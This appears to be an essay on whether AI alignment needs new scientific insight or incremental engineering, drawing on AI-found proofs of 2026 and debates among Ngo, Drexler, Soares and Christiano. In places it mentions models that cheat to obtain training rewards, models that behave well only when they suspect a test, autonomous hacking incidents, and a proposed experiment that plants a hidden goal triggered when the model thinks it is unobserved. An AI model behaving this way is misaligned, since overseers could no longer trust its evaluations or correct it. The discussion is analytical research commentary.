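The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are a newer test of whether solutions come with explanations. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as roughly the claim that a problem about meeting many constraints at once can be extremely hard to solve, even when a poor approximation is enough.

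Suppose you have to color a set of dots, and each rule links two dots so that the color of one determines the color of the other. If some coloring satisfies every rule, you can find it quickly by choosing a color for one dot, following the rules from there, and trying another color if you reach a contradiction. This method fails if even a few rules must be broken. The conjecture implies that with enough colors, even when some coloring satisfies 99% of the rules, finding one that satisfies just 1% is as hard as any problem in NP.

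Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband Aaronson (2026) published the messages she sent him on the night of the release. She found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI. It relied on earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results didn't rule this out, and its central construction was a new and bizarre recursive code. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code.

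Her complaint closely matches Aaronson's sign 6, the lack of an overview of how a proof gets past known barriers, so a reader who followed his list would have put the paper aside even though the proof is correct. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

An unreadable paper can still contain an insight that somebody else can explain. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) used AI to extract the main new devices from 38 groups of OpenAI's manuscripts. The device in the Unique Games proof encodes colors and then tests the code with random noise. The noise almost never changes the color that an honest encoding stands for, but it exposes the simpler patterns that a dishonest encoding could exploit. In 2018, researchers proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose but could not fit them into a full proof. The AI proof keeps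 the test simple and changes the noise, so that an existing theorem still applies. A specialist who heard this explanation could see why the idea would matter. But nobody chose the approach because it looked promising. According to OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning, the conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a different problem.

The same problem has often come up with human proofs. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow recalls that as a student in 1985 he checked every step of Johan Håstad's handwritten proof of the switching lemma, a basic result about simple circuits. When his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, he had none. He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

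The delay can now be much shorter. The Komlós conjecture concerns arrows of length at most one. It says you can choose whether to add or subtract each arrow so that no coordinate of the total exceeds a fixed limit, however many arrows or dimensions there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts how simpler proofs followed a technical one found with an AI research agent. Much of the technical proof's advanced mathematics turned out to be needed only for the best possible limit, and later authors found an elementary proof.

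Some of the AI proofs had a clear idea from the start. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, discusses how many colors it takes to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colors with a network of 1,581 points, and Gasarch assumed that OpenAI had ruled out five by finding a larger network. The proof instead shows that if any five-coloring exists, then so does one regular enough to analyse with measurement and averaging, and that no such regular coloring is possible. Gasarch saw this as a new approach to a problem where searching had reached its limits.

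The proofs of VP≠VNP, the algebraic analogue of P≠NP, are also easier to summarise. The permanent and the determinant are both calculated from a square grid of numbers. Each product multiplies one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The permanent adds all such products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. With *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. A 30-by-30 grid has more than 10³² products. The minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant, but the AI proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable one, since the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

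A day after the Anthropic and OpenAI proofs were released, Aaronson could describe both as a difficult compression step followed by a diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. He expected diagonalization to get the proofs past the natural proofs barrier, which blocks arguments that rely on an easily tested property shared by most hard functions. Diagonalization needs no such property because it concerns a single function constructed for the proof. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) adds that Anthropic's proof uses diagonalization in only one of its two cases.

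Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme for separating the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry and the mathematics of symmetry. The programme had the sort of large, explicable idea that Ngo looks for, but a more direct method solved the problem. Fortnow could not say what this means for the programme's future.

Fortnow and Aaronson, who both know the field extremely well, also disagreed about where the new results lead. Fortnow remained pessimistic about P versus NP, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation. A day later, after further OpenAI results, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P≠NP was not far off.

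Among the 38 groups of manuscripts, Xie found many new devices but no new foundational theory, and the manuscripts often applied an established method in a new setting. One five-page proof used a 1983 theorem to settle a 1979 question about whether a particular infinite group allows a consistent way of averaging over its elements. This counts against the view that famous problems usually need an insight on the scale of relativity. But these are selected successes too. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it was given. The rest may include the ones that need a bigger idea. A system that can try a huge number of combinations may also need fewer insights than a person.

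### What a proof checker makes possible

People can accept a proof they don't understand if a machine has checked it. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected the proof to stand because no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet been retracted, while several without one had. He also expected that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain and reconstruct the ideas, which would probably take years.

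Lean checks a proof of whatever formal statement someone gives it, and Gasarch warns that the statement may not be the theorem they had in mind. For a famous conjecture, experts can compare the formal statement with the one they have used for decades. Alignment researchers have no agreed formal statement of what it means for an AI system to pursue what people intend. Even if they had one, they would need to show that it holds for a particular trained network acting in the world, and that claim is much harder to write down than a theorem about prime numbers.

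So an alignment proposal that was as hard to follow as the Unique Games proof would have no certificate of correctness to make up for it. Someone who claimed that it solved the problem would still have to explain why, as Ngo and carboniferous_umbraculum both want. A checker also makes bad ideas easy to discard, so a mathematician can try a thousand strange approaches and keep the one that passes. Shimi's advice to make many mistakes and learn from them quickly depends on finding out which ideas were mistakes, and in alignment that is often difficult.

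## Is alignment a problem for insight or for engineering?

Eric Drexler thought Ngo had taken his examples from the wrong kind of work. In his comment he called alignment "an engineering task, not a scientific task", because it aims to make something rather than understand something that already exists. He wrote that hard scientific problems might well need compelling insights, but that this was beside the point. He said people had solved the hard problem of spaceflight without any special insight, and had gone from vacuum tubes to nanoscale electronics by improving and combining a great many components.

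### Rockets and their tests

Drexler's comment leaves out how much science the rocket engineers started with. They had Newton's laws, and in 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for how much speed a rocket can gain. The gain equals the speed of the exhaust times the natural logarithm of the rocket's full mass divided by its empty mass. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, allowing for gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3 km/s, a single-stage rocket has to weigh about 23 times as much full as empty. Engineers could therefore work out on paper that dropping empty stages on the way up would be better. Similarly, the inventors of the transistor relied on the quantum theory of solids. Drexler is right that the engineers needed no great insight of their own, but this was partly because physicists had already supplied several. Alignment researchers have no comparable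 equation for predicting the limits of a method.

A faulty rocket valve also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. If an engine fires 1,000 times without a failure, and the firings are independent and resemble real use, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) points out that a model's worst misbehaviour may be very rare, and may come mainly when the model expects nobody to detect it. If a model can recognise tests, passing 1,000 of them supports the 0.3% limit only for its behaviour in tests.

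But engineers who work on computer security do have experience with adversaries. Ngo observes that building very secure software takes different skills from building ordinary software, and that it usually doesn't get built unless security is some team's main priority. So his objection applies when engineers improve average performance and hope the rare failures will disappear too, but it doesn't rule out engineering that starts from the rare failures.

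A great insight would still leave plenty of engineering to do. In a comment on Ngo's essay, anonymousaisafety, who had a background in safety-critical autonomous systems, imagined that someone had produced a formally verified algorithm for aligned AI. The verification could still have a bug. The compiler could introduce an error, radiation could flip a bit in memory, and the people running the system could misuse it or get used to ignoring its faults. Safety engineers go through such failures one by one, asking how bad each would be and whether anyone would notice it, and they sometimes reject a design that had seemed sound.

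### Gathering data while theory is lacking

Ngo had allowed for Drexler's view. He wrote that if developers scale up existing algorithms cautiously enough, they may get aligned AIs that can solve the full version of the problem for them. In a footnote, he guessed that Yudkowsky would agree with most of the essay but strongly disagree with this point. According to Ngo, Yudkowsky thinks the core problem is so hard that no amount of "prosaic" engineering (work on AI built with known methods) could plausibly prevent catastrophe without major new insights.

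Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter, saw engineering as a way to get those insights. He hoped that working on the problem bit by bit would make it clearer, and profound ideas easier to find. He thought that scientists in any field who lack a clear theory but can gather more data should do so, and should build better tools for gathering it. Ngo fully agreed and edited the essay, which now recommends continued empirical and engineering work as one strategy, as long as researchers watch for novel phenomena that might point them in the right direction.

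Readers of Ngo's retrospective on the field, *What just happened?* (2026), debated the same question using the steam engine as an example. One said the steam engine came more than a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. Another replied that James Watt's engine depended on the research of his friend Joseph Black, who had discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam. Earlier engines wasted a lot of heat by cooling the cylinder at every stroke to condense the steam. Watt condensed it in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. But the second reader granted that thermodynamics owed a lot to engineering, and that Black was more of an experimenter than a theorist.

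The history supports Helm-Burger, but people could run bad steam engines for decades and learn from them. A reviewer of *Defining alignment research* pointed out that some methods work when failures are tolerable and you can fix the system after each one, but that you need more robust methods when even one failure is unacceptable. Helm-Burger's advice is therefore safest while AI systems are too weak for a failure to be catastrophic.

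For people who want to look for insights directly, Ngo tentatively listed four places to start:

- how existing large models think, extrapolating from there to later ones
- human minds, through ideas such as predictive coding (the brain constantly predicts its own sensations and learns from the errors) or the division between fast intuition and slow deliberation
- how groups think, for example how a corporation divides up a task
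- agent foundations

He warned that the more abstract the work is, the more care it needs to have any chance of succeeding. A commenter, iivonen, asked instead about a mathematical argument that aligned AI is impossible or unlikely. Mathematicians sometimes spend years trying to prove that something exists, then find in an afternoon that it can't.

### Soares, Christiano and the hard bits

That July, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022) made a more detailed case against the engineering approach. Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. His model for this is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but once people became clever enough,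 they invented birth control. By then, much of their power came from culture and textbooks rather than genes.

Soares asks whether each research plan would help with such a turn. One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting something. He compares this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, which is far easier to define than truth, and he thinks people have basically no idea how to keep a highly capable system aimed even at that. A plan that relies on truthfulness therefore assumes that the hard part, keeping such a system aimed at a chosen goal, is already solved.

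He thinks Drexler's proposal to split the work among many specialised AI services is an attempt to get around the problem. In his view, either the services would lack the heart of intelligence and make little difference, or one of them would have enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem.

Soares's post also combines Ngo and the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah into an imaginary optimist, whose plan is to train the system with these dangers in mind "and hope for the best". Soares calls this a fairly straw version of their views. Even so, by Soares's standards, Ngo was relying on small clever ideas himself, though he had just told the field that its insights were too small.

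By Soares's rough count, at least nine approaches assumed the key problems away or hoped to avoid them. About three lines of research with MIRI's support attacked part of the problem, and one or two others might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. He called the problem "normally hard" and said very little effort was going into it. He expected research like MIRI's to take a century to succeed at its current pace, though 50 people might succeed sooner than the three to six then trying.

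Paul Christiano, whose work on ELK was among the plans Soares criticised, replied in the comments. He thought researchers should find and work on the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely, while accepting that others will turn up later. He wrote that Soares's sense of where the hard part lies had not had much contact with reality or formal reasoning.

At the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and his colleagues write down specific ways an AI's abilities might extend beyond its training. For example, it might have a model of cause and effect that holds in unfamiliar places, or keep learning by trial and error after release. They then ask whether an alignment method would extend just as far, and add any gap to their list of problems. Christiano wanted Soares to name a way of thinking for which this approach would fail.

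John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem may be the hard part. When several plans fail in ways that feel similar, he would rather work out what the failures have in common than study one of them closely. Christiano was happy to look for common causes, but he didn't think the sharp left turn came from any such pattern, because existing plans already fail for more basic reasons that people can describe.

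He also offered an analogy from cryptography. In a man-in-the-middle attack, an eavesdropper poses as each of two people to the other and reads everything they send. A cryptographer who works on preventing this attack is making progress, and a sceptic who complains that the real difficulty is that "security is really hard" hasn't suggested anything better to work on.

Christiano's approach has the advantage that people can find out when they are wrong. But it would miss a danger that nobody can describe until a system is capable enough to exhibit it, and Soares expects something close to this. He does not think people will get much more advance evidence than they had in 2022. If a language model learned to answer moral questions as easily as it learns to explain jokes, he would see that as almost no evidence about whether its alignment will last. He may be right, but a view that predicts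 so little doesn't help other researchers much in choosing what to do next.

### Ngo's later case for science

After 2022 Ngo moved closer to MIRI's approach. He says he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety and took it up only around 2024.

*Defining alignment research*, from that year, begins with the difficulty of defining the term, since much of the work that people call alignment research also makes AI more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks. Ngo therefore suggests sorting research by how much it focuses on the worst things a model might do, and by how much it tries to understand the model's thinking rather than just make the model work.

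| | Average behaviour | Pessimistic cases | Worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling up models | RLHF | Resisting inputs designed to cause failures |
| Science of behaviour | Studying how training works | Helping people supervise tasks they can't check alone | AI control, which aims to keep models from doing harm even if they try |
| Science of cognition | Finding concepts inside models | Mechanistic interpretability, which works out what a network computes | Agent foundations |

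Ngo uses "alignment research" only for work near the bottom right, and "capabilities research" only for work near the top left. He compares machine learning with psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner tried to explain language as learned responses to stimuli. Noam Chomsky objected that people understand and produce an enormous range of sentences they have never encountered. Ngo thinks models that behave consistently across many different tasks raise the same difficulty, because their behaviour becomes hard to predict without knowing what goes on inside them.

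Ngo also applies his 2022 heuristic to alignment research done by AI systems. He expects big scientific breakthroughs to be fairly simple and easy to recognise, like a new theory in physics, so people could check the AI systems' results. The hard-to-read AI proofs of 2026 make this less certain. Machines could check those proofs, but without a similar check for a theory of cognition, people would have to judge it by its predictions.

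By 2025, Ngo was attempting such a theory himself. It is meant to be "scale-free", describing an intelligent agent through the interactions of smaller agents within it, which in turn contain still smaller ones. He hoped to search neural networks for the patterns the theory predicts, map the subagents behind an AI's behaviour, and watch them for signs of lying. In his example, the largest subagents might account for 80% of the variation in an AI's choices and the next level down for 80% of the rest, for a total of 96%.

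One reader expected current networks to be too messy to have such a structure. Another answered that if agents tend towards this structure as they become more powerful, the theory should fit more dangerous agents better. Ngo said he would pursue the theory even if he didn't expect the later steps to work.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo turns his preference into a criticism of the whole field. He argues that science advances when people develop insightful new concepts that together form a new picture of the world, which replaces the old one. He thinks most alignment research has stopped aiming for this. One of Anthropic's most senior alignment researchers told him that the best way to track the company's progress was to use Claude, its AI model, and see how aligned it was. He considers agent foundations the only part of the field that is reliably good to promote, though he thinks some mechanistic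 interpretability work could also lead to a scientific revolution.

His main criticism is that the field set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities but advanced capabilities faster instead. The second post of the series gives RLHF as an example. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. Such a result is valuable to anyone selling a chatbot, whether or not they care about alignment.

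Ngo concedes in the same post that Christiano was right about how AI would develop, since developers have come much closer to artificial general intelligence without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But Ngo thinks people confused this prediction with a research strategy. Developers may need to understand intelligence to align such an AI, even if they can build it without that understanding.

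One reader objected that intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said this about motion before Newton, or about life before Darwin, and that a subject you don't understand looks just like one that is messy. His reply is a good reason to keep looking for a simple theory, but it isn't evidence that one exists. An early contributor to agent foundations called the field extremely fun but said it has little connection to the AI systems people are now developing. Another reader doubted that science does more good than tinkering, and contrasted atomic physics with penicillin and better crops.

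A longer reply on LessWrong said that new concepts rarely displace old ones until an experiment distinguishes between them. Michelson and Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether and found none, which counted in favour of Einstein's theory. Yudkowsky's theory that AI systems would have unpredictable goals came long before there were systems to test it on. Most of the evidence came after 2024, from large language models that did things such as cheating to obtain their training rewards. If this is right, conceptual work identified the danger before engineering produced most of the evidence for it. That order fits Helm-Burger's advice better than Ngo's preference for agent foundations.

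### The evidence of 2026

Some researchers now think the engineering is nearly enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. The next month David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress.

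*How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) estimates the remaining work by comparing person-years of effort. It puts alignment above the development of steam engines and probably below the Apollo programme, and guesses that the field is 10–20% done, though not on track to finish in time. Such a figure makes sense if Drexler is right that the work adds up piece by piece, but nobody can say what fraction is complete if the field lacks a crucial idea.

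The best recent result for the engineering side comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents researched how to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery of users, and jailbreaks (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). For each failure, the agents proposed training methods and data aimed at improving the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without losing much general ability.

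The best methods reduced the failures significantly. The improvements persisted on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits of longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat ideas from experienced researchers, and agents that started from human ideas did no better than those that started without them.

This is the loop that Drexler describes, with AI systems doing the improving. It is good news for the easy version of the problem, in which cautious engineering produces AI that can help with the rest. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-characterised failures, which people already know how to measure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. The increase in size was also modest compared with the more than 100-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and the hard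 version requires a method that survives any increase in capability.

A reader of *What just happened?* wrote that technical AI safety had become surprisingly good. Ngo found this bizarre given the year's autonomous hacking incidents, in which AI models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The incidents show that current training leaves serious failures in place, but they do not settle whether more engineering would remove them, because developers noticed these failures and can now train and test against them.

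A stronger experiment would test whether researchers can fix failures they do not know about. One team could give a model a hidden goal that affects its behavior only when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. A second team, human or automated, would then try to align the model without knowing the goal. If the same methods kept removing such goals as models grew 100 times larger, Ngo and Yudkowsky would have much less reason to insist on a major insight. If the resulting models passed every benchmark but kept their hidden goals, Drexler would have to explain which further components could help.

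Soares would probably remain unconvinced by success on models that had not yet taken a sharp left turn. He has said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without such a turn, though he could not specify the thresholds in advance. Ngo has said he would feel significantly better about Anthropic's existence if the company had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment.
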